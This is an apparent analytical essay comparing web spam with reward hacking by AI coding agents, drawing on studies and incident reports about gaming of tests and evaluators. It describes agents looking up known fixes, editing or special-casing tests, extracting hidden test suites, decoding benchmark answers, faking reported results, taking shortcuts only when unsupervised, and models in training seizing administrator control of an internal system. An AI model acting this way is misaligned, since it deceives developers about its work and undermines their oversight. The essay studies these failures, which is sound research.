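The two proxies look equally good to someone who keeps the top tenth of answers. Keeping a smaller fraction gives better answers with the first proxy but worse ones with the second. A score of 100 on the second proxy requires either quality of about 100, which is practically impossible, or an error of about 100, which happens once in a million answers. Almost every answer with such a score is therefore an ordinary one with an enormous error.

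*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this can happen even if developers penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. If the errors have heavy tails, a model can answer as before nearly all the time and occasionally produce something with an extreme score. An exploit worth 10,000 points that appears in one answer in a thousand adds 10 points to the average while hardly changing the model's overall behaviour. The score can grow without limit while quality stays no better than it was before training. If the errors have light tails and don't depend on quality, relaxing the penalty leads to better and better answers.

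*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) offers a rough guide to how selective one can safely be when errors have heavy tails. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, keeping less than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%. This guide is probably too cautious in many cases. In the example above, it would allow discarding only the bottom 13% of answers, but quality keeps improving until only about the top tenth are kept.

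As long as the error is independent of quality, heavy tails can waste the effort of searching but can't make the selected answers worse than average. For that, the largest errors have to occur where quality is low, as on a web page where keywords have pushed out the recipe. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out a case of this kind. The goal has an average of 1 and can't fall below 0, and large errors are much more likely when it is close to 0. Someone who accepts only items that score above m will get an average goal of roughly

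(η/m)^(b − 1)

where η is the smallest possible error and b is higher for lighter tails. If η is 1 and b is 3, accepting only scores above 10 reduces the average from 1 to about 0.01. With b at 4, a lighter tail, it falls to about 0.001. A lighter tail is worse here, the reverse of what one might expect from the independent case. Knowing how common large errors are is therefore not enough, and a developer would also need to know where they occur.

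It is unclear how often real evaluators have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched directly for text with extreme scores, but the best they found scored only slightly above normal and was so improbable that a model would have to change a great deal to produce it. They cautioned that the errors are probably not independent of quality, and that future sources of reward could behave differently.

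They also noted that a reward with an upper limit rules out this kind of runaway score. The limit also caps the size of the error, but the error can still be large enough to leave nothing of value. For coding agents, the share of tests passed can never exceed 100%, yet the lookup-table compiler scored 97% and compiled nothing outside the visible tests.

### Whether more capable agents cheat more

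The evidence on current agents is mixed. Zhao and colleagues ranked models by their results on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. All the models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden ones. Even the strongest still had some gap.

Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own models, found nearly the opposite in June 2026. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. The benchmark uses problems that people have already fixed in public software, so the fixes may be online or in a project's own records. An AI auditor read each attempt without knowing whether it had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had looked up the known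 fix instead of working it out.

Jain also reports how scores changed when Cursor removed the projects' later history and blocked nearly all internet access. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. The table shows the loss in percentage points on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, at different effort settings, which control how much work a model does on a task.

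| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | | | 0.9 | | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | | | 3.5 | 3.8 | |
| GPT-5.5 | | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | |

The losses grew from one Claude model to the next but not from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. They also tended to grow with effort, which is better evidence about search strength because the model stays the same. The pattern is uneven, and some of the differences are small enough to be chance.

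Cursor has an interest in how people see rival models and public benchmarks, and it recommends its own private benchmark as an alternative. But it also reported that its own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, the most of any model in the study. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. If the tests for some of those tasks reject correct repairs that differ from the published one, looking up the published repair may be the only way to pass.

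The two studies conflict partly because they measure different things. The gap that Zhao and colleagues measured includes programs that failed the hidden tests because the model couldn't make the parts work together. Better models fail this way less often, so the gap shrinks even if they are just as willing to cheat. The agents in that study also had to build large programs from scratch, so there was no known fix to find. Cursor's tasks had answers that an agent could look up, and more capable agents are better at finding them.

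A simple model shows how capability can push in both directions. Suppose that an agent cheats only when it can't solve a task honestly. If p is the chance that it can solve the task, t the chance that it tries to cheat when it can't, and s the chance that the cheating works, then it succeeds by cheating on a share of tasks equal to

(1 − p) × t × s

Suppose t is 0.5 throughout. A weak agent that solves 40% of tasks and whose exploits work 20% of the time cheats successfully on 6% of tasks. A better agent that solves 70%, and whose exploits work 60% of the time, cheats successfully on 9%. An excellent agent that solves 95%, and whose exploits work 90% of the time, does so on only about 2%, because it solves most tasks without cheating. If the developer then gives the excellent agent harder tasks, of which it can solve 30%, its share rises to about 32%. It would therefore look like the most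 honest of the three in a study that used the original tasks, and the least honest in one that gave it the harder tasks.

Cursor's figures suggest that agents sometimes look up answers before they are stuck. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 87.1% of tasks, and 63% of those successes were looked-up repairs, which accounts for about 55 percentage points. The score fell by only 14 points when Cursor blocked access, so Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Looking it up may simply be quicker for an agent that has no stake in doing the work itself.

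Results for a single model also vary widely between settings. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews the evidence on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. According to this review, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) found that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. The same model lost less than a point in Cursor's comparison. Rogero also reports that METR found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often on its main set of software tasks than any other public model it had tested, although Cursor had seen no rise among earlier GPT models.

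Opus 4.8 shows the same inconsistency in the other direction. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave it and eight other models twenty repair tasks from three large open-source projects, with the answers out of reach. Nearly all the others searched for the answers anyway. Opus 4.8 did almost nothing suspicious, and Gui concluded that recent Claude models no longer had the problem. That seems too strong, given that Cursor caught the same model looking up most of its successful repairs. The two studies used different tasks, access and instructions. Jain reports that models tried to cheat more when told to keep working without stopping, so the instructions may account for some of the difference.

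Training could matter more than general capability. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Newer models are often more capable and have also had more of this training, so it is hard to tell which of the two is responsible for their exploits. Gui similarly describes searching for leaked answers as a shortcut that models learned in training environments where the answers did leak.

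### Harder tasks

The evidence on difficulty is more consistent. In Gui's experiment, models usually started with honest work and began looking for the answer only when they got stuck. One model, asked to fix a bug in the Linux kernel, reasoned that it was probably taking part in a benchmark. It then looked through the project's records for a later version, tried the network and searched the rest of the machine. It found nothing and fell back on its own analysis.

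Gui estimated a task's difficulty from how much a model's results varied over repeated runs. Apart from Opus 4.8, none of the eight models searched for the answer on one task where the standard deviation was 0.64. Two did on a task where it was 0.70, six where it was 0.85, and seven where it was 1.03. But a task that a model always fails has no variation, so this measure identifies tasks at the limit of a model's ability rather than the hardest ones. Some of the searches may have been innocent, since Gui counted looking through system folders, which programmers sometimes have good reasons to do.

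Rogero reports similar findings from Thaman and METR, in which models that behave well on standard tasks may start to cheat on harder versions. Task length also seems to matter. In SpecBench, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some short tasks were also risky and some long ones went well.

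Spammers probably respond to difficulty in a similar way, since a site owner whose page already ranks first has little reason to pay for links. But only one page can rank first, so a search engine will always have site owners who can't get there honestly. An agent's developer, by contrast, can keep it away from tasks it is unlikely to solve, or check its work on them more carefully. To do this, the developer must estimate which tasks those are, and can't rely on a high score on the visible tests if the agent may have cheated to get it.

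## What each side knows about the evaluator

Knowing where an evaluator is weak can shorten the search for exploits. Spammers and AI agents learn about evaluators in different ways, which affects whether a developer can protect a test by keeping it secret.

### Learning from results

A search engine can keep its ranking formula secret, but anyone can see which pages come first for a query and guess what they have in common. Google also publishes its spam policies, which help honest site owners but show spammers what it looks for, and internal documents sometimes leak. Spammers also run experiments, testing risky ideas on cheap sites before using whatever works on the sites that earn them money, because Google may remove a site from its results.

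Spammers' experiments on search engines are slow and hard to interpret. Suppose a search engine demotes any page that repeats a keyword more than a secret number of times, somewhere between 1 and 1,000. If every test page clearly showed whether it was over the limit, a spammer would need only ten pages, because each result would rule out half of the remaining numbers. But if other influences on the rankings make each result correct only 60% of the time, he would need about 65 pages to be 95% sure of each answer, or about 650 in total. By the time he finishes, the engine may have changed the limit.

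An agent in training gets a score for every attempt, and far fewer other factors obscure what caused that score. Depending on the setup, it may also see the tests, the grading code or a description of the benchmark. After training, it often starts each task with no memory of earlier ones and may never find out how it scored.

| | Spammer | Agent in training | Agent at work after training |
|---|---|---|---|
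| Results of its own attempts | Changes in ranking, after a delay | A score for every attempt | Only the tests it can run, in many cases |
| Results of others' attempts | Every page in the rankings | Scores from many attempts, which all change the same model | Usually none |
| The rule itself | Guidelines and leaks | Sometimes tests or grading code | Sometimes tests, grading code or a published benchmark |
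| Memory | Years of experience | Changes to the model's weights | What it learned in training, plus the current task |

### Gaming a rule that everyone knows

Secrecy would matter less if an evaluator could work well with a public rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies when this is possible. It opens with the finding that children whose parents own more books tend to do better at school. If a school selected pupils by how many books their parents own, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

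In the model, the evaluator publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, who can then change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to them and rejection −1, so they will make a change only if it gets them accepted and costs less than 2. The evaluator tries to judge them by their original features.

Suppose that the children who will do well are exactly those whose families own at least 100 books, that a place at the school is worth $500 to any family, and that a book costs $10. If the school requires 100 books, every family with at least 51 will get in, because 49 more books cost only $490. The school can correct for this by requiring 149. A family with 100 books will then buy 49 more, but a family with 99 won't, because it would have to spend the full $500 that a place is worth. The school admits exactly the right children even though it published its rule and parents gamed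 it, but families with 100 to 148 books have to buy books they don't want.

This works because the school knows what gaming costs. If books were free, every family could meet any requirement. Hardt and colleagues tried their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, and it did better than a standard classifier even when their estimates of how hard gaming was for the spammers were only roughly right. The method would be harder to use on a coding agent. The lookup-table compiler exploit took work to write, but an agent that already knows an exploit may find using it easier than solving the task honestly, and then raising the pass mark wouldn't help.

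### When the rule is secret

Hardt and colleagues didn't consider secrecy a robust alternative, because a rule can leak and outsiders can often learn it from the evaluator's decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when outsiders learn the rule imperfectly. It mentions a German project that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret credit-scoring system SCHUFA. In the paper's model, people see the features and results of some other people, estimate the rule from these, and change their own features to do well under that estimate.

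In the school example, suppose the school keeps its requirement of 149 books secret and parents conclude from their friends' results that 140 is enough. Deserving families with 100 to 139 books buy enough to reach 140, and those with 140 to 148 buy none. The parents' guess is only 6% too low, but every deserving family that started with fewer than 149 books loses its place. If parents guessed 160 instead, only families with 100 to 110 books would lose their places, because they would think the requirement too expensive to meet.

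Ghalme and colleagues call the change in the evaluator's error rate the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate with the secret rule − error rate with the public rule

They proved that secrecy raises the error rate if the share of people whose results it changes is more than twice the error rate of the public rule. Suppose a public rule is wrong about 5% of people, and making it secret changes the results of 12%. Secrecy can correct at most the original 5%, so at least 7% must be new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 2 percentage points.

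In simulations by Ghalme and colleagues, keeping the rule secret raised the classifier's error rate. With artificial data, the increase was about 50 percentage points when people saw only a few examples, and it stayed near 30 even when their estimates of the rule were very accurate. With 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, it was about 9 points when applicants saw few examples and about 4 when each saw 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have passed if the rule were public failed when it was secret. Applicants with few social connections did worse because they had less to learn from. One would have got her loan if she had changed nothing, but her poor estimate of the rule led her to alter her application, and she was rejected.

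The applicants' behaviour was simulated, and the correct answers were the site's own risk grades instead of records of who repaid. More importantly, the evaluator had set its standard as if everyone knew the rule. If the school knew that parents believed the requirement was 140 books, it could require 140, and the only families it wrongly admitted would be those with 91 to 99 books. Ghalme and colleagues likewise showed that an evaluator can learn a good rule if it knows how people will respond. They also found cases where secrecy reduced errors. Their work therefore gives good reason not to assume that secrecy is harmless, but it doesn't show that evaluators should always publish their rules.

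Changing the rule often can hurt the evaluator. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who can't see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. If they give each rule γ times as much weight as the one after it, the evaluator may make about 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as it would with a public rule, or ten times as many when γ is 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier is the number of different starting points that people can disguise as the same one. These are worst-case results for evaluators that don't randomise, so a real search engine might do much better. Honest site owners who follow last year's advice could easily suffer when the engine changes its formula.

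An evaluator can also reveal part of its rule. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes a scheme that gradually releases enough information for qualified people to pass, but too little for unqualified people to game the rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the evaluator instead announces several possible rules and secretly chooses one. For example, a firm might tell applicants that an interview will cover either problem solving or basic algorithms. Applicants who know only one topic would have to learn the other to be sure of passing, and some would decide it isn't worth the effort. In theory, this can make the evaluator more accurate than if nobody gamed it.

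Hikri and Rosenfeld concluded that a moderate amount of ambiguity works best. But they assume that people make an effort only if it guarantees success under every possible rule. A spammer with a hundred disposable sites would accept a 50% chance of success on each, and so might an agent that can try again without penalty.

### Hiding tests from an agent

Garrabrant thought in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that secrecy might stop ordinary adversaries but probably not superintelligent ones. No existing agent is clearly superintelligent, so current evidence is mostly about ordinary ones. It also shows how secrecy fails, which makes it easier to judge whether greater intelligence would matter.

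In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied the effect of hiding tests from coding agents. They altered the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that the correct answer was 2, while a test required 3. They told agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, and in most of their main experiments also told them to stop and report any faulty test. An agent could therefore pass only by violating the instructions, which the researchers counted as cheating.

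ImpossibleBench contains 349 tasks based on repairs to real software and 103 based on shorter programming problems. Each task has one version in which a single expected answer is wrong and another in which two tests contradict each other. On the repair tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time with one wrong answer and 54% with contradictory tests. On the shorter problems with one wrong answer, it cheated only 2.9% of the time.

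Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating on the repair tasks to nearly zero, but it also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. When agents could read the tests but not change them, their honest performance recovered. Read-only access worked especially well with Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. It did not stop agents from writing programs that recognise a test and handle it as a special case.

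Hiding the tests took away the opportunity to cheat, because an agent that can't see an altered test has little way of knowing which wrong answer it needs. The near-zero rate therefore doesn't show that the agents had become less willing to cheat. Zhong and colleagues think most of the remaining passes came from agents that wrote more flexible programs to allow for unexpected tests. The loss of honest performance is similar to the harm Ghalme and colleagues found, since an honest agent may also need the tests to understand what the evaluator wants.

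Knowing the tests did not determine whether an agent would cheat, either. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% and that of OpenAI's o3 from over 85% to 33%, even though the tests were the same. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help on the repair tasks, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. By contrast, a request from Google is unlikely to stop spammers who know how to beat a filter.

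Letting agents submit several times, with feedback, raised their average success on the original repair tasks from 80% to 83% and their cheating on the contradictory versions from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. They also found more cheating on the contradictory versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, which seems to conflict with the evidence on difficulty in the previous section. But every contradictory version was impossible to solve honestly, and agents may have found it easier to cheat where the original software was easier to understand.

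The evaluator also has trouble seeing what the agent is doing. When Zhong and colleagues asked other language models to look for cheating in the agents' records, the models caught 86–89% of cases on the shorter problems but only 42–65% on the repairs. In one case that a monitor missed, the agent had justified its answer as necessary for compatibility with older software.

These were 2025 models, and newer agents have found ways to reach hidden tests. Rogero reports that in June 2026 METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol using its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. On another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A developer who wants to keep tests secret must therefore ensure that the agent's own program can't reach them when it runs.

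### Learning the rule from scores

Complete separation may still not be enough during training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models to solve programming problems. The proxy was an incomplete test program with three known weaknesses. The models saw the problems but not the tests or any description of the weaknesses. The researchers measured the true goal with a complete set of tests that did not affect training.

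At intervals, they showed their main model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same set of finished programs and asked whether each program was correct, whether the test program would accept it, and how a faulty program could get through. Two AI judges scored its answers, and human annotators agreed with the judges on 92% of the examples they checked. The table shows when each ability passed a chosen threshold and when exploits became common.

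| Development | Training step |
|---|---|
| The model judges whether a program is correct | 27 |
| The model predicts what the test program will accept | 47 |
| The model explains how to exploit the test program | 103 |
| At least 25% of the model's own programs are exploits, in two checks in a row | 164 |

By the end, the model passed the flawed tests about 86% of the time. Its score on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12%.

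The model's answers also helped predict what it would do later, where its current behaviour alone would have misled a developer. Versions that used exploits less than 5% of the time but did well on all three questions were using them 37% of the time, on average, twenty steps later. Versions that already used exploits 15–30% of the time but did badly on the questions reached only 25%.

Beigi and colleagues then changed the evaluator without telling the model. When they fixed two of the three weaknesses, the model moved to the remaining one, which then accounted for 85–91% of its exploits. Its explanations of that weakness improved 12 to 17 steps before it began exploiting it more. When they switched to the complete tests, exploits fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, and later to 3%, but the model could still explain the exploits almost as well as before. After 80 steps they brought back the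 flawed tests, and the model returned to a 25% exploit rate in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

The exact lead times mean little, because there is no natural way to compare a score for explaining exploits with a rate of using them. The model also knew about programming tests before this training, so it may have been learning to apply that knowledge rather than learning about this evaluator. Its response to the unannounced changes is better evidence that it was learning about the evaluator. When Beigi and colleagues suppressed the internal activity associated with the three abilities, the exploit rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on a separate coding measure fell only from 61% to 59%. This suggests the knowledge contributed to the exploits, but the intervention also increased ordinary failures. The study covers only coding tasks with weaknesses the researchers already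 knew about.

Even with these limits, the experiment shows that hiding a test program is a weak defence when its scores still reach the training process. The 14-billion-parameter model was far from the strongest available in 2026, and it didn't need to break into anything because training rewarded whatever the test program would accept.

### Recognising the benchmark

A spammer knows he is dealing with Google, but an agent may first have to work out that it is taking a test. According to Rogero, Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes inferred that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and then tried to find and decode the benchmark's answers online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures in separate runs.

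The effect on the model's score was small. Anthropic said in a correction to the model's system card, a document about its abilities and safety, that an improved check had flagged 11 unintended solutions when several agents worked together. When Anthropic reran those questions with the leaked material blocked, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If the three lost answers account for that drop, the benchmark has about 1,250 questions, and the check flagged fewer than 1% of them. Some of the 11 solutions may not have involved identifying the benchmark.

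These numbers show how a test can lose its secrecy without anyone leaking the answers to the agent, though they aren't evidence that Opus 4.6 owed its high score to cheating. Researchers publish benchmarks so that others can check their results, and an agent with internet access can read what they publish. A developer could keep the questions private, but outsiders would then find it harder to verify the scores.

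### When an agent knows more than a spammer

An agent in training can usually learn more about its evaluator than a spammer can. It gets far more results, each tied to a particular attempt, and everything it learns goes into one model. An agent that can read the tests knows even more before its first attempt. Spammers come closest to this when a search engine's internal documents leak.

The agent probably knows less about its evaluator than outside actors do when it has a single task, no feedback, and tests that are kept well separated from it. A spammer can study successful pages for years and eventually find out whether a trick works. The agents in the Hugging Face incident never saw how the scorer treated their answers, and they put great effort into deceiving a check that apparently didn't exist. More intelligence might have helped them guess better, but it couldn't have shown them how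 their answers were scored.

Garrabrant divides adversaries into ordinary and superintelligent, but for current agents it therefore seems more useful to divide them by access and feedback. Secrecy can work against a strong model that receives no scores and still fail against a much weaker one that receives thousands. Garrabrant may still be right about superintelligent agents, which might infer a hidden rule from very little evidence or find a way past the separation.

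Developers can also keep a second set of tests and never train on the results, as Beigi and colleagues did with their complete tests. This is harder for a search engine, which reveals something about its signals whenever it uses them to rank pages. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends a similar arrangement for ordinary random error, with one proxy to optimize and another, whose errors are independent, to estimate the true value. The second set of tests will remain informative only if the developer uses it sparingly. Each time the developer discards a model for failing those tests and trains another, the model that is finally kept is a little more likely to be one that can pass them without doing the work.

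## Whether exploits are selected or planned

A model can pass hidden tests without doing the work, either by working out what they check and passing them on purpose or without ever detecting that the tests exist. The scores would look alike in both cases, but the two kinds of model would probably behave differently once the developer changed the tests.

### Selection, control and planning

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski divided optimization into two kinds. A selection process produces an option, evaluates it and tries again. The search program AIDE did this when it kept the highest-scoring version of the compiler. A control process gets only one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has to steer by what its sensors detect during the flight.

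Control doesn't require planning, since a thermostat controls the temperature without predicting anything. A chess program is also a controller, because every move counts, but it picks each move by examining many possible ones. This kind of planning is selection inside a model of the world. Demski pointed out that such a search can do only as well as its model allows. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, planned at length against a check that apparently didn't exist.

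Web spam can arise either way. Suppose that 1% of travel sites have a block of city names at the bottom of each page, left there by a template, and that the block happens to raise their rankings. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every site lasts a month, and that new owners then copy sites they find in the search results. If a site with the block attracts 1.5 times as many copies as one without it, then after n months

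sites with the block / sites without it = 1.5ⁿ / 99

After a year, the ratio of sites with the block to sites without it is about 1.3, so 57% of sites have it, though perhaps nobody knows why those sites do well. If the search engine then demotes sites with the block, so that they are copied half as often as other sites, their share takes about seven months to fall back to 1%.

A single spammer who understands the engine could add the block to all his sites in a day and remove it as soon as he expected a penalty. He could also use a trick that combines two changes, each of which lowers a page's ranking when made alone. Site owners who copy each other would rarely find that trick, because they have little reason to copy a site that has made only one of the changes.

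| | Selection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| How an exploit starts | Some variant happens to contain it | The agent expects it to work |
| What happens to bad ideas | The evaluator scores each one | The agent can reject them before acting |
| After the evaluator changes | The exploit continues until low scores remove it | The agent can switch at once if it learns of the change |
| Steps that pay off only together | Rare | Possible if the agent understands the evaluator well enough |

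In this example the crowd selects and the individual plans, but it could easily be the other way round. Real spammers plan, for instance by testing risky ideas on cheap sites. The market also selects among them, because those whose plans fail eventually give up. A trick may therefore be common because many spammers thought of it, or because the ones who happened to use it are still in business.

A single trained system can also learn an exploit without planning it. Rogero describes a 2018 study of neural networks that learned to find pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising scans from hospitals with high pneumonia rates. The networks did much worse on unfamiliar scans. They only classified images, so they could hardly have intended to mislead anyone, and training kept whatever reduced their errors on the training scans.

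Demski suspected that selection and control might be ways of analysing a system more than types of system, and said he was still somewhat confused about the distinction. Both kinds of analysis are useful for AI agents, because training selects among possible behaviours and can select a tendency to plan.

The Goodhart categories don't show whether an exploit was selected or planned. In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and Kumar linked regressional and extremal effects to selection and causal effects to control. But Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, caution that assigning a failure to a category requires evidence of its mechanism, not just a symptom. Distinguishing selection from planning therefore requires evidence about how an exploit began or how it responds to change.

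### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes what looks like selection without a plan. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the company found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. Mentions of these creatures became still more common with GPT-5.4. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which came with instructions to be playful. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per answer as the rest.

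During training, OpenAI had used a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without creature words, the signal tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. Nobody at OpenAI had wanted the model to mention goblins more often. Some answers happened to mention them, the signal scored those answers higher, and training made similar ones more likely.

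Goblins also became more common, by nearly the same proportion, in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, where the reward signal did not apply. A model that mentioned goblins only to earn the reward would have had no reason to do so there, and it could have told the two situations apart by the instructions. OpenAI thinks later training helped spread the habit because the models were trained to imitate their own earlier answers. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. Spam spreads in much the same way when new site owners copy a template that includes a useless block of city names.

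OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool.

This is a company's account of its own mistake, based on word counts and reward scores, not a study of the model's internal representations. Still, planning would add nothing to the explanation. The case also shows that a selected habit can spread well beyond the situations where it earned reward.

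### Agents that settle too early

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studied selection under more controlled conditions. It adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, so that language models could play them as text. The agent sees a grid of symbols and receives a visible reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers want. In one environment, Boat Race, the agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles around a track. It is supposed to complete laps, but it can also earn reward by stepping on and off the same arrow.

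The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their method runs several attempts from the same starting point and makes the above-average ones more likely. Suppose three out of four attempts go back and forth over one arrow and earn 22 each, while the fourth sets off around the track, gets lost and earns 2. The average is 17, so training makes the back-and-forth movement more likely and the attempted lap less likely. After enough such rounds, the agent no longer tries to go around the track.

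Before training, the models did badly on both measures, with no such gap between them. After training, the 7-billion and 14-billion models earned a visible reward of about 22 in Boat Race but a hidden score near 0, when completing laps could have earned a hidden score of about 50. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence, because a model that immediately finds the nearest reward has little incentive to try anything else. They tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the agent to explore, letting it see more of its own history and rewarding more varied output. None of these solved the problem, and the exploration prompts only delayed it.

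Lack of exploration may not be the whole explanation. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the task, but it earned a visible reward of only about 24. If that is typical, a Qwen2.5 agent that discovered laps would have gained almost nothing by switching to them, and better exploration alone wouldn't have fixed that.

In another environment, the agent loses visible reward for taking a shortcut only if a supervisor is present, but the shortcut counts as a violation in the hidden score either way. Without training on the task, all four of the larger models took the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was there, which an agent trying to avoid punishment wouldn't do. The trained 14-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 40, close to the estimated maximum, and a hidden score of about 25. Its visible reward could hardly have been that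 high if it had kept losing points under supervision, so it had probably learned to take the shortcut mainly when the supervisor was absent.

Such an agent does not need to foresee the punishment. Training could have weakened its tendency to take the shortcut in grids that contained a supervisor. If so, selection can produce behaviour that depends on whether someone is watching, at least when training includes both situations. However, the runs with this model had not fully converged, and small grids are very different from ordinary programming work.

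### Agents that work out what will pass

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested agents on longer tasks, such as cleaning data, searching service logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing lost records. The agents could run commands, write programs and edit files. Unlike the tasks in ImpossibleBench, each task had an honest solution, and Thaman did not mention cheating or oversight in the instructions. Some tasks stood alone, while others formed chains of up to seven, in which later tasks depended on the results of earlier ones.

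The benchmark scores honesty separately from success. A grading program that the agent can't reach recomputes the correct answer, and a set of rules checks the agent's recorded actions for six types of exploit:

- taking answers from files near the task
- tampering with the code that measures the result
- skipping or faking required steps
- satisfying a weak format check without real content
- tailoring the work to visible checks
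- disrupting the evaluation

When Thaman reviewed 50 runs that the rules had flagged, he agreed with 47 of them. He found no missed exploits among 50 others.

The 13 models dated from 2025 or earlier. Their exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero (95% confidence interval 10.0–18.5%). DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6% (0.1–2.6%). The difference between the two is unlikely to be due to chance. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning. Because all of their later training differed, Thaman treats the result as strong evidence of an association with reinforcement learning but not as a clean test of its effect.

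One of R1-Zero's runs is a good example of planning. The agent had to train a statistical model and report the model's performance. It read the program that would check its submission and worked out that the program never loaded the trained model. It then submitted made-up performance figures and an empty model file. Because the agent could predict how the program would respond, it didn't need to submit many variants to find one that passed.

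Reinforcement learning may therefore strengthen a general habit of working out what the evaluator will accept, as well as particular tricks. An agent with that habit can find exploits it has never used before. Thaman's comparison is consistent with this, though it can't distinguish a general habit from a large collection of specific ones.

Harder tasks also led to more exploits. In versions with more data, tighter limits and extra checks, R1-Zero's exploit rate rose to 22.3%, and none of the 13 models had a lower rate than on the original tasks. In the chains, exploits became much more common at the fifth task, the first that agents couldn't check for themselves. This could mean agents weigh honest work against cheating, but a simple habit of taking shortcuts when stuck would produce a similar pattern.

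Most of these agents don't seem to have been determined to cheat, since they mostly did the work once the easy exploits were gone. When Thaman restricted access to files, protected the evaluation code and checked each step, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, at 82.8% compared with 83.2%.

More recent models have shown greater persistence. According to Rogero, OpenAI staff described in August 2026 how models in training had exploited an internal software system for over two months, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI revoked the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. A fixed habit would not easily explain how they replaced the route they had lost. Selection probably contributed too, since training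 may have rewarded successful exploits and made the models more inclined to look for new ones.

### What stated reasoning can show

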